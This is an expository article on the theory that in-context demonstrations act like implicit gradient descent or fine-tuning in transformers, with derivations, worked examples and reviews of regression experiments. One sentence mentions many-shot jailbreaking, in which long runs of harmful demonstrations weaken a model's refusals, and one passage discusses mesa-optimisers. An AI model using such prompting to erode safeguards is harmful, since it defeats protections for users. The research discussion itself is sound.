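# In-Context Demonstrations as Implicit Fine-Tuning: The Gradient-Descent View of Why Many Examples in a Prompt Shift a Model's Behaviour

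## What does it mean to say a prompt works like fine-tuning?

A language model predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training by a procedure called gradient descent and stay fixed while people use the model. A user can still change how the model answers by placing a few worked examples in the prompt before the question. This effect is called in-context learning. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have proposed that it amounts to a kind of training, in which processing the examples has the same effect as taking steps of gradient descent on them.

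Suppose someone wants a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A prompt for the job might run as follows.

> Sentence: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat. Sentiment: negative.
>
> Sentence: A warm, funny film with a superb cast. Sentiment: positive.
>
> Sentence: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment:

The two labelled reviews are demonstrations, or shots, and the unlabelled one is the query. The model continues the text, ideally with "positive".

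The same labelled reviews could instead be used for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's stored weights. A developer would run the model on each review, measure the probability it gave to the correct label, and adjust the weights slightly to raise that probability. The altered model would then receive the query without any demonstrations. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the source of the review template above, compares a model given up to 32 demonstrations in its prompt with the same model trained for one step on each of those examples, in the same order.

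Prompting and fine-tuning differ in obvious ways. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) describes new data as sitting either in the weights or in a temporary state that the frozen model recomputes on every forward pass (one run from input to output). Demonstrations affect the model only while they are in the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its new weights for every later query. The side effects of the two methods also differ. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on a task improved a model's answers to prompts without demonstrations but made it worse at learning from demonstrations. Since the two methods are not the same operation, the claim that a prompt works like fine-tuning must be about either the answers or the computation that produces them, and the difference between these two claims matters a good deal.

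Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the practice widely known with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They typically gave it 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in its context window, the 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) it could process at once. They reported that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the demonstrations or only recognised tasks it had met in training. In August 2022, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) turned to tasks simple enough to analyse in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, training small models from scratch on prompts made of numbers. The gradient-descent proposals came at the end of that year. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) made one in *Transformers Learn In-Context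 by Gradient Descent*, working with small models, and credited Akyürek and colleagues with parallel work on the same hypothesis. Dai and colleagues made theirs about language models pretrained on ordinary text.

Context windows have since grown much larger. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At GPT-3's rate of demonstrations per token, that window would hold roughly 5,000 to 50,000 demonstrations, as many as in many of the fine-tuning sets Brown and colleagues had in mind. It also leaves room for many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker uses a long run of harmful demonstrations to weaken a model's refusals. Maleki, Sen and colleagues describe the hypothesis that each layer of a model carries out one step of gradient descent as "still-debated" in their May 2026 review,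 *High-Dimensional Statistics*.

### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of similar blocks, or layers (96 in GPT-3). The vector computed for a token at a given layer is called its activation. Each block has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network, and each part adds its output to the activation it received.

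Attention moves information between tokens. The block multiplies the activation of each token $i$ by three weight matrices to get three new vectors: a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of a prompt; every token has one.) To update token $j$, the block takes the dot product of $q_j$ with the key vector of each token up to and including $j$. This gives a score for how well the two match. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

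$$\text{output}_j=\sum_{i\le j} a_{ij}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(k_i^{\top}q_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le j}\exp(k_m^{\top}q_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. A block usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

Much of the mathematics uses a simplified version, linear attention, which leaves out the softmax:

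$$\text{output}_j=\sum_{i\le j} (k_i^{\top}q_j)\,v_i$$

Suppose three tokens have scaled attention scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax attention gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights, so the token with score 0 contributes nothing, and a token with a negative score would have its value vector subtracted. If the prompt contained the same three tokens twice, the linear output would double, but the softmax output would not change because its weights must still sum to one. Results about linear attention therefore do not automatically apply to standard transformers.

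Both sums include only tokens up to $j$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token's activation depend on that token and earlier ones, but not on later ones. In the review prompt, the activations for the second review can reflect the first, but those for the first can't reflect the second, so swapping the two reviews changes the computation.

The feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), comes after attention. In the original design, it multiplies the activation by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies by another matrix. It does this for each token separately. Attention is the only part of the block that carries information from one token to another, so the demonstrations can affect the answer only through attention. This is why the gradient-descent theories all start there.

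### What a gradient step does

Training needs a measure of how wrong a model is, and this is the loss. For language models the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The theory mostly works with something simpler, a linear model that predicts an answer $y$ from an input $x$ by computing $Wx$. Its loss over $N$ examples is the squared error:

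$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

The gradient of $L$ is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss most. A gradient step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each example contributes its current error multiplied by its input, and gradient descent repeats the step many times. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a single example or a small batch for each step and recomputes the errors before the next one.

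The order of the examples somewhat affects the result of SGD, but not of full gradient descent. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ that starts at zero, a learning rate of 0.1, and two examples that no single weight can fit, input 1 with answer 2 and input 2 with answer 2. One gradient step on both together moves $w$ to 0.3 in either order. SGD on one example at a time ends at 0.52 if input 1 comes first and at 0.56 if input 2 does. A transformer with a causal mask may also depend on order, so comparing how much each method's result changes with order is one way to test whether they are doing the same thing.

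The formula for $\Delta W$ also has the same general form as linear attention. Both are sums with one product for each example, and von Oswald and colleagues based their construction on this similarity.

### Four claims in one phrase

The weights in these formulas may be the transformer's own, or they may belong to an internal model, a small predictor such as a linear regression that the transformer fits to the demonstrations within one forward pass. "In-context learning is gradient descent" can therefore mean different things, and people who accept it in one sense have often gone on to use it in another. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) makes the most useful distinction, which is between two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, there exist transformer weights that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient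 descent. The second is that this equivalence holds for any weights produced by pretraining and for any well-defined task. Two further claims are distinct from both of these.

The weakest version is an existence claim, that some setting of the weights makes a transformer carry out gradient descent on an internal model. This concerns what the architecture can express, so it can be proved by writing down query, key and value matrices and checking algebraically that the output for the query input equals the internal model's prediction after a gradient step. One such set of matrices is enough, and no model has to be trained. It matters whether the proof needs linear attention, how many layers one gradient step takes, and how inputs and answers must be arranged in the tokens.

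Whether training on suitable tasks finds such weights is a separate question. A transformer can express many functions that training never reaches, and Maleki and colleagues list as an open problem that most theories lack a guarantee that standard training recovers the weights they construct. Von Oswald and colleagues use their section headings to distinguish what linear attention "can" emulate from what trained transformers "do" mimic. Evidence that training finds such weights has to come mainly from experiments. In Garg and colleagues' set-up, each training prompt contains inputs and answers from a newly drawn function, such as a random linear one, and the model has to predict the next answer. They count a class of functions as learned in context if the model's average error on new prompts falls below a chosen threshold.

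Low error cannot show which algorithm the model uses, though. An exact least-squares solution and a long run of gradient descent can give the same predictions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats gradient descent as one algorithmic target among others. Better evidence would come from comparing the trained weights with the constructed ones, or from testing on prompts where a few gradient steps and an exact solution give different answers. The result may also depend on the training tasks, so a finding for one family of tasks may not hold for another.

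The claim that matters most for deployed systems is the strong correspondence: that in-context learning in a pretrained language model matches fine-tuning of that model's own weights on the same demonstrations. Dai and colleagues are its main source. Shen and colleagues give it an exact form. Let $M_{\Theta_0}$ be the pretrained model, $S_1,\dots,S_N$ the demonstrations and $x$ the query, and let $\Theta_S$ be the weights after some training algorithm has used the demonstrations. The algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning if

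$$M_{\Theta_0}(S_1,\dots,S_N,x)=M_{\Theta_S}(x)$$

for every choice of demonstrations and query from the task. Since the equation has to hold every time, one reliable disagreement refutes it for that algorithm. Shen and colleagues grant that this may be too much to ask, and that a version restricted to certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations might be more reasonable, but they add that nobody has said what the restrictions should be. Most of the useful evidence is then a matter of degree.

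Experiments on small transformers give only indirect evidence about whether prompts work like fine-tuning in language models. The small models are trained on the same kind of prompt they are tested on, a series of input-answer pairs from one family of tasks. Language models are trained on ordinary text, which contains such series only occasionally. A more direct test is to give a pretrained language model demonstrations in its prompt, fine-tune a copy on the same demonstrations, and compare the two. Agreement on the top answer is weak evidence, because any two methods that teach the task will agree wherever both are right. Stronger evidence comes from comparing the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the activations inside the model, and the effect of reordering the demonstrations.

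The fine-tuning recipe matters too. Dai and colleagues trained only the matrices that produce key and value vectors, reasoning that demonstrations directly affect only those vectors. That choice is defensible, but a researcher who can freely choose the learning rate, number of steps and subset of weights is more likely to find a match by luck. A convincing test would fix the recipe in advance or show that the match holds under different recipes.

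The remaining claim is that the effect of any context can be written as a weight change. This sounds like the strong correspondence but is much easier to establish. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) look for a change to the MLP's weights that would make the model give the same output without the context as the unchanged model gives with it. They call this update implicit because the hardware never computes it; the actual forward pass only has the same output as one with altered weights. This claim can also be proved with algebra. The algebra doesn't involve learning, so it applies even to a prompt with no demonstrations and to a transformer whose weights are still random. To establish the strong correspondence, one would also have to show that the implicit update resembles the update that fine-tuning on the demonstrations would have produced, and for a pretrained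 language model that has to be measured.

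## How can attention carry out a step of gradient descent?

The mathematical link between gradient descent and attention is older than the transformer. It concerns linear layers, the parts of a neural network that multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights. Every gradient step adds to that matrix one product per example, an error signal times the input. After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the weights are therefore

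$$W=W_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,x_t^{\top}$$

Here $W_0$ stands for the starting weights. The error signal $e_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on $x_t$, multiplied by minus the learning rate. Applying the trained layer to a new input $x$ gives

$$Wx=W_0x+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,(x_t^{\top}x)$$

The second term is linear attention, with the training inputs as key vectors, the error signals as value vectors and the new input as the query vector. This way of writing a trained layer is called its dual form. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, proved this equivalence in terms of attention for any linear layer in a network trained by gradient descent, and stressed that none of the mathematics was new. They traced it to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern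 recognition*, who showed that the perceptron, an early trainable classifier, was a case of their more general method.

The dual form is exact, so if a new input is orthogonal to every training input, all the dot products are zero and training has no effect on the output. Shuffling the stored pairs leaves the sum unchanged, although the order of training did affect the error signals, because each $e_t$ depends on the weights at that step. Irie and colleagues note that the decomposition is not unique, since the same matrix can be split into products in other ways, which matters when the derivation starts from attention.

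### Reading the dual form backwards

Dai and colleagues do start from the attention side. Let $x'_i$ be the activations of the demonstration tokens, $x_j$ those of the tokens in the query, and $q$ the query vector of the token that has to produce the answer. They remove the softmax and the scaling factor "for ease of qualitative analysis", and the attention output then splits into two parts:

$$\text{output}\approx\Big(\underbrace{\sum_j W_Vx_j\,(W_Kx_j)^{\top}}_{W_{\text{ZSL}}}+\underbrace{\sum_i W_Vx'_i\,(W_Kx'_i)^{\top}}_{\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}}\Big)\,q$$

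The first matrix comes from the query's own text. It gives the attention output for a prompt with no demonstrations (ZSL is short for zero-shot learning), so they treat it as the starting weights. The second matrix comes from the demonstrations, and they treat it as the update. They call the value vectors $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients" by analogy with the error signals in the dual form.

The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it shows only that demonstrations act like some change of weights. Calling that change a gradient step adds very little, because some loss always has the required gradient. For any value vectors $v_i$ and key vectors $k_i$, one gradient step on the loss $-\sum_i v_i^{\top}Wk_i$ adds a multiple of $\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}$ to $W$. That loss has no minimum and does not compare predictions with correct answers, so a step on it is not learning in the usual sense. The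 gradient-descent description is informative only if the value vectors are errors on a loss worth reducing.

Dropping the softmax also matters because, with it in place, demonstrations reduce the attention weights on the query's own tokens. The "starting weights" therefore do not stay fixed as the update is added. If the first token in the earlier softmax example were a demonstration and the other two belonged to the query, removing the demonstration would raise the query tokens' weights from 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.73 and 0.27. In layers after the first, the activations $x_j$ already contain information from the demonstrations, so $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ differs from what the model would have computed without them.

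*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) keeps the softmax by writing its exponential as a kernel, a similarity function that equals a dot product between transformed vectors: $\exp(k^{\top}q)=\phi(k)^{\top}\phi(q)$. Apart from the normalising denominator, attention is then linear in the transformed vectors, so the dual form applies without special weights or tokens. The exact $\phi$ has infinitely many entries, but randomly chosen features can approximate it. The kernel accounts for the softmax but does not turn the value vectors into prediction errors.

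### A layer whose value vectors are errors

Von Oswald and colleagues choose the weights so that the value vectors are errors of a familiar kind. In their construction each demonstration is a single token that joins the input to its answer, $(x_i,y_i)$. The internal model is a linear regression with starting weights $W_0$, and the query token is $(x_q,-W_0x_q)$. The layer has one head and no softmax, and a projection matrix $P$ multiplies the head's output before the layer adds it to the token. With $I_x$ and $I_y$ as identity matrices of the size of the input and the answer, the weights are

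$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I_x&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I_y\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I$$

The proof takes a few lines. The key and query matrices keep the input part of a token and erase the answer, so the match between demonstration $i$ and token $j$ is $x_i^{\top}x_j$. The value matrix turns demonstration $i$ into $(0,\;W_0x_i-y_i)$, which is the internal model's error on that demonstration. Summing over the $N$ demonstrations and multiplying by $P$, the layer adds to token $j$ the vector

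$$\Big(0,\;\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}x_j\Big)=(0,\;-\Delta W\,x_j)$$

where $\Delta W$ is exactly the change that one gradient step on the squared error would make to $W_0$. The answer entry of the query token therefore moves from $-W_0x_q$ to $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_q$. Multiplying it by $-1$, which a final projection can do, gives the prediction of the internal model after the step.

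The layer never writes down the new weights $W_0+\Delta W$. It subtracts $\Delta Wx_i$ from each demonstration's answer instead, and for the squared error the two are interchangeable:

$$(W_0+\Delta W)x_i-y_i=W_0x_i-(y_i-\Delta Wx_i)$$

### A worked example

In a small example, the internal model has two inputs, one output and $W_0=0$. The first demonstration has input $(1,0)$ and answer 2, the second has input $(0,1)$ and answer $-1$, and the query is $(1,1)$. The step size is 1 and the loss is averaged over the two demonstrations.

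By gradient descent, the errors at the start are $0-2=-2$ and $0-(-1)=1$. The step is

$$\Delta W=-\tfrac12\big[(-2)(1,0)+(1)(0,1)\big]=(1,\,-0.5)$$

and the prediction for the query is $1-0.5=0.5$.

In the attention calculation, the demonstration tokens are $(1,0,2)$ and $(0,1,-1)$, and the query token is $(1,1,0)$. Each demonstration has an attention score of 1 with the query. The answer entries in their value vectors are $-2$ and $1$, which sum to $-1$. Multiplying by $\eta/N=1/2$ gives $-0.5$, and flipping the sign gives $0.5$ again.

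With a step size of 2, gradient descent moves the weights to $(2,-1)$ and the attention layer multiplies by 1 instead of 1/2, so both predict 1. Least squares gives the same prediction, because the weights $(2,-1)$ fit both demonstrations perfectly. One step is enough only because the two inputs are orthogonal and equally long. With correlated inputs, no single step size would reach the least-squares weights in one step for every set of answers.

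### Why K layers give K steps

Layers can be stacked because each one outputs tokens in the same format as its input. After the first layer, demonstration $i$ holds $x_i$ and the adjusted answer $y_i-\Delta W_1x_i$. A second layer with the same matrices computes the value $W_0x_i-(y_i-\Delta W_1x_i)$, which equals $(W_0+\Delta W_1)x_i-y_i$, the error that remains after one step. Its output is therefore the second gradient step, and after $K$ layers the query token holds $-(W_0+\Delta W_1+\dots+\Delta W_K)x_q$.

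In the example with step size 1, the first layer changes the demonstrations' answers from 2 and $-1$ to 1 and $-0.5$. The second layer moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.75, and each further layer would halve the remaining distance to 1.

A stack of layers must differ from a standard transformer in two ways. One is that the query token must be left out of the keys and values, because its answer entry holds a running prediction and the loss covers only the demonstrations. Von Oswald and colleagues note that a single layer with $W_0=0$ can include the query token harmlessly, since its value vector is zero. After the first layer, the token's answer entry is no longer zero, so the exclusion matters in a stack.

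The other departure is that every demonstration must attend to all the others, including later ones, which a causal mask forbids. For a single layer the mask makes no difference, as Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh point out in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), because the prediction comes from the last token, which can attend to everything before it. For many layers the mask changes the algorithm, as Ding, Levinboim and colleagues showed under one choice of weights in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023). The layers converge to the least-squares solution when there is no mask among the demonstrations, but with the mask they follow a form of online gradient descent, which processes examples one at a time and may not reach that solution even as the number of examples grows without limit.

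The difference can be large even with two demonstrations. Suppose the first has input 1 and answer 2, and the second has input 2 and answer 2. The least-squares weight is then 1.2. With a small step size, a deep stack of unmasked layers approaches this weight, while a masked stack approaches 1, which fits the second demonstration exactly but misses the first. If the demonstrations are swapped, the masked stack approaches 2.

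Masked attention can still perform exact regression. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) gives a masked version of the construction, in which the update at each token is a gradient step on a loss over the sequence up to that token. It also describes stacks of masked layers that can be followed by a single gradient step, whose result approaches the least-squares solution as the number of layers grows.

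### A construction with separate tokens and softmax

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) reached a similar result in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, with a longer proof that uses a more standard transformer. The proof keeps the causal mask, the softmax and the MLPs, and puts each input and each answer in its own token. They define four basic operations: copying entries from an earlier token to a later one, multiplying two matrices stored in the same token, dividing, and applying a linear map plus a constant. They show that a single transformer layer can perform any one of these.

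Nine such operations in a row give one step of SGD on one demonstration. The first copies the input $x_i$ into the token that holds its answer. The following ones compute the prediction $w^{\top}x_i$, subtract the answer, multiply the error by $x_i$ and apply the result to the weight vector $w$, which the layers write into the activations explicitly. The updated vector then moves to the next token, where it meets the next input. The loss includes a penalty on large weights, so the step is

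$$w'=w-2\alpha\,(x_i\,w^{\top}x_i-y_ix_i+\lambda w)$$

with learning rate $\alpha$ and penalty $\lambda$. One step takes a fixed number of layers, whatever the dimension $d$ of the input, and activations whose size grows in proportion to $d$.

Akyürek and colleagues' construction needs a new group of layers for each demonstration, whereas von Oswald and colleagues' processes all the demonstrations together in one layer. At about nine layers per demonstration, GPT-3's 96 layers could handle only about ten demonstrations. Akyürek and colleagues present their counts as upper bounds, so a version that needs fewer layers may exist, but this one can't be how a model uses hundreds of demonstrations.

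Akyürek and colleagues also use the same four operations to compute ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) from its exact formula, adding one demonstration at a time, with activations whose size grows as $d^2$. Transformers can therefore express both gradient descent and one of its main alternatives, but these proofs don't show which one training produces.

### What the proofs assume

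The one-layer construction depends on conditions that ordinary language models do not obviously meet. Shen and colleagues give the most critical account of these conditions. Later work has shown that some can be dropped, usually if a new condition is added.

In text, an input and its answer occupy different positions, so von Oswald and colleagues add a preliminary attention layer to join them into one token. Each input token carries a code for its position, and its query vector matches the code of the next position, so the layer copies the answer from there. A causal mask would block this, because it copies the answer backwards. Copying the input forwards into the answer's token, as Akyürek and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

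The internal model is also only a linear regression, which is far too simple for language. An MLP placed before the attention layer relaxes this limit. If the MLP transforms each input $x_i$ into $m(x_i)$, the attention layer takes a gradient step on the error of $Wm(x_i)$, and the internal model can be as nonlinear as $m$. The demonstrations still adjust only $W$, so $m$ must already have been learned in training.

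The missing softmax has been studied the most. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) shows that if the tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Gamma$, the output of a softmax layer for a token $z$ approaches $W_V\Gamma W_K^{\top}W_Qz$ as the prompt grows. This limit is linear in $z$ and matches linear attention that averages over the tokens instead of summing. The paper's bound on the gap shrinks with prompt length, but more slowly when the tokens are more spread out. The result justifies leaving out the softmax in a single layer for long synthetic prompts, but it may not hold for language, because the words of a real prompt are neither independent nor Gaussian.

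Dragutinović and colleagues keep the softmax and change the description of the step. Their task is classification with cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained on. For inputs of length one,

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_q\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)=e^{-1/\sigma^2}\exp\!\Big(\frac{x_i^{\top}x_q}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The left side is a standard kernel of width $\sigma$, and the last factor is what the softmax computes before it normalises. One softmax layer therefore equals one gradient step in the kernel's feature space if the internal model starts from zero and the tokens combine inputs and answers. The softmax denominator becomes part of the step size, so the step is smaller when many demonstrations lie close to the query. Ordinary training cannot set its step size this way because the query arrives only after training. The layer in effect fits a slightly different predictor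 for each query.

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found a case in which the softmax is exactly what the algorithm needs. The answers $y_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$, the internal model is a weight vector $\theta$, and $z_i=y_ix_i$. The loss is exponential, $L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i\exp(-\theta^{\top}z_i)$. Dividing its gradient by the loss itself gives

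$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,z_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(-\theta^{\top}z_i)}{\sum_m\exp(-\theta^{\top}z_m)}$$

The $a_i$ are softmax weights, so one softmax head computes a step of this normalised gradient descent exactly, and $L$ layers compute $L$ steps. With more layers, $\theta$ turns towards the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin. The construction still needs a special layout, in which each demonstration enters as the product $z_i$, an extra token holds $\theta$, and the output is a weight vector instead of an answer to a query.

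Shen and colleagues also object that the projection matrix $P=\frac{\eta}{N}I$ depends on the number of demonstrations, whereas a trained model has one fixed matrix for prompts of every length, and that the formula divides by zero when there are no demonstrations. Softmax attention removes most of this difficulty because its weights sum to one. In Zhang and Cao's construction, the step size does not depend on the number of demonstrations. Whether a layer divides by that number also affects what happens as a prompt gets longer.

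Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed matrices are almost all zeros. They calculate that if the input and the answer each had 4,096 entries, as activations do in the open language model LLaMA, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and about 75% of those in the value matrix. The matrices in real models are much denser. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only the products of the matrices matter (keys with queries, and the projection with values). Multiplying $W_K$ and $W_Q$ by the same rotation fills both with nonzero numbers and leaves every attention score unchanged. If a model also stored inputs and answers in rotated coordinates, even the products would look dense. Zhang and Cao allow even more freedom, since two of the four blocks in their combined key and query matrix can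 contain any numbers. A fairer test would be to look for the structure of the products in a suitable set of coordinates, or for the algorithm's effect on the activations.

### One built-in loss

Gradient descent can reduce any differentiable loss, but each constructed layer implements the update for only one. In the regression layer, squared error enters only through the value matrix, which computes $W_0x_i-y_i$. The prompt supplies the examples but cannot change the loss. To reduce the absolute error instead, the layer would need the sign of $W_0x_i-y_i$, which no choice of its linear matrices can compute. The layer contains no separate optimiser that could be given a different loss. Zhang and Cao's construction for the exponential loss likewise has its own weights and token layout.

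This limits what we can conclude from the constructions about optimisers inside models. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimisers, a term from AI safety for a learned model that itself runs an optimisation process. On the usual definition, such a model searches possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The regression layer reduces an error on the demonstrations, but it does not represent the objective in a form that could be swapped for another, and it does not evaluate the consequences of its outputs in the world. It is evidence that a forward pass can contain a learning rule, but it has little bearing on whether a forward pass can also contain a planner.

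A single step may not be enough to identify which loss the layer is reducing. With $W_0=0$, the regression layer predicts $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,x_i^{\top}x_q$. Dragutinović and colleagues show that linear attention can also take a step on cross-entropy from zero weights, and the class scores are the same sum, with $y_i$ now a vector that marks the correct class. The updates for the two losses differ only from the second step on, when the cross-entropy errors depend on the probabilities that the updated internal model assigns.

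Because these constructions fix the loss in advance, they leave out a large part of what a language model must do, which is to identify the task. The same film reviews could serve as demonstrations for judging sentiment, guessing the genre or translating into French, and the model has to infer from the answers which of these the user wants. In the constructions, the training designer chooses the form of the task, and the demonstrations supply only the numbers. A larger circuit might hold several such layers, each with its own loss, and use the prompt to select among them, but neither von Oswald and colleagues nor Akyürek and colleagues build one.

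## Do transformers trained on simple tasks learn gradient descent?

Researchers mostly use regression problems to test whether trained transformers learn the algorithm that the hand-built weights implement. For these problems, they can calculate exactly what each candidate algorithm would predict.

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention and 9.5 million weights on 32 million prompts. Each prompt used a new linear function $y=w^{\top}x$ of 20 inputs, with the entries of $w$ and $x$ drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. They scaled the squared error so that always answering zero scores 1. The model's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations, which are enough for least squares to recover the function exactly, and 0.0006 after 40.

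Memorization can't explain this result, because picking the best match among the 32 million functions seen in training would have left an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 functions did almost as well as the original, even though the best match among those would have left an error of about 0.5.

The algorithm a transformer learns also depends on its training tasks. When only three of the 20 inputs affected the output, the model nearly matched Lasso, a form of regression that favours weights of exactly zero. On random decision trees, its error after 100 demonstrations was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard program for learning trees. No linear model of the raw inputs can fit such trees, so gradient descent on a linear model can't fully explain what transformers learn to do in context.

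### One trained layer against one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer, small enough to compare with gradient descent weight by weight. Each prompt held 10 demonstrations of a linear function with 10 inputs, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the layer had to predict one further answer. They compared the trained layer with the hand-built layer, which takes exactly one gradient step from zero. They set the hand-built layer's step size by searching for the value with the lowest error over 10,000 tasks.

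The two layers had the same loss. On 10,000 new tasks, they made nearly the same predictions, and the linear predictors they computed from the demonstrations had nearly the same weights.

The researchers also averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, entry by entry, after correcting for differences in scale that don't affect the output. The averaged layer had the same loss as the two original layers, which would be unlikely if the originals were unrelated solutions.

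The trained layer also matched the gradient step on inputs from a wider interval than the one used in training. Their losses rose together, because both had a step size suited to the old interval. The researchers also applied the trained layer many times in a row, which it had never been trained for. When they reduced both step sizes, its loss fell at the same rate as that of repeated gradient descent.

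### Why training one layer leads to a gradient step

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that perfect training would give this result. Their theorem covers one head of linear attention in which each token joins an input to its answer. The inputs and the function's weights come from standard Gaussian distributions, and the answers may contain Gaussian noise. Under these conditions, any layer weights that achieve the lowest possible average error make the layer predict $\eta\sum_i y_i\,x_i^{\top}x_q$ for some positive $\eta$, which is the hand-built layer's gradient step from zero.

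The proof starts from the fact that the layer's prediction is linear in the query, so the layer in effect computes a weight vector from the demonstrations. The ideal vector is the ridge regression solution, but computing it requires inverting a matrix, which one linear attention layer can't do. The layer can only combine the sums $\sum x_ix_i^{\top}$, $\sum y_ix_i$ and $\sum y_i^2$. Flipping the sign of every answer should flip the sign of the prediction, which rules out the first and last sums. Rotating all the inputs should rotate the weight vector in the same way, which leaves only a multiple of $\sum y_ix_i$.

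The same paper extends the result to answers from nonlinear functions, such as random neural networks of any depth, as long as neither rotating the inputs nor flipping the sign of the functions changes the functions' distribution. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression, even though no linear function fits the answers. The one-layer match is therefore weaker evidence for the general theory than it looks, because a layer this limited will end up taking a gradient step on many different tasks when it can't do anything better.

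One gradient step also leaves a large error. With $d$ inputs, $n$ demonstrations and no noise, the best step size (for a loss averaged over the demonstrations) is $n/(n+d+1)$, and the remaining error, on Garg and colleagues' scale, is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$. For 20 inputs and 40 demonstrations that is 0.34, more than 500 times the error of their 12-layer model, so their model does much more than one gradient step.

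### Preconditioning

Plain gradient descent works badly when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as real inputs usually do. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 1 and 1/16. With a step size of 1, the first step removes all the error in the first weight, but each step removes only a sixteenth of the remaining error in the second, so 82% of it is left after three steps. A larger step size would reduce the second error faster, but above 2 the first weight would diverge. Preconditioned gradient descent avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step. Here the matrix would multiply the second component by 16, so one step would correct both weights.

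Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that a linear attention layer can reach its lowest average error with a step of this kind. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and the functions' weights come from a standard Gaussian distribution. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs along the $i$th principal direction of $\Sigma$, the layer multiplies that component of the gradient by

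$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

This approaches $1/\lambda_i$, the ideal correction, as the number of demonstrations grows. With few demonstrations, the second term in the denominator makes the multiplier smaller. In the example above, 20 demonstrations would give multipliers of about 0.91 and 8.4 instead of 1 and 16. Mahankali and colleagues found that the correction is exactly a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$ for functions whose weights tend to be larger where the inputs vary less.

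The preconditioner is learned during training and stored in the layer's weights, so it reflects the training inputs rather than those in the current prompt. This makes the trained layer different from a general-purpose optimiser.

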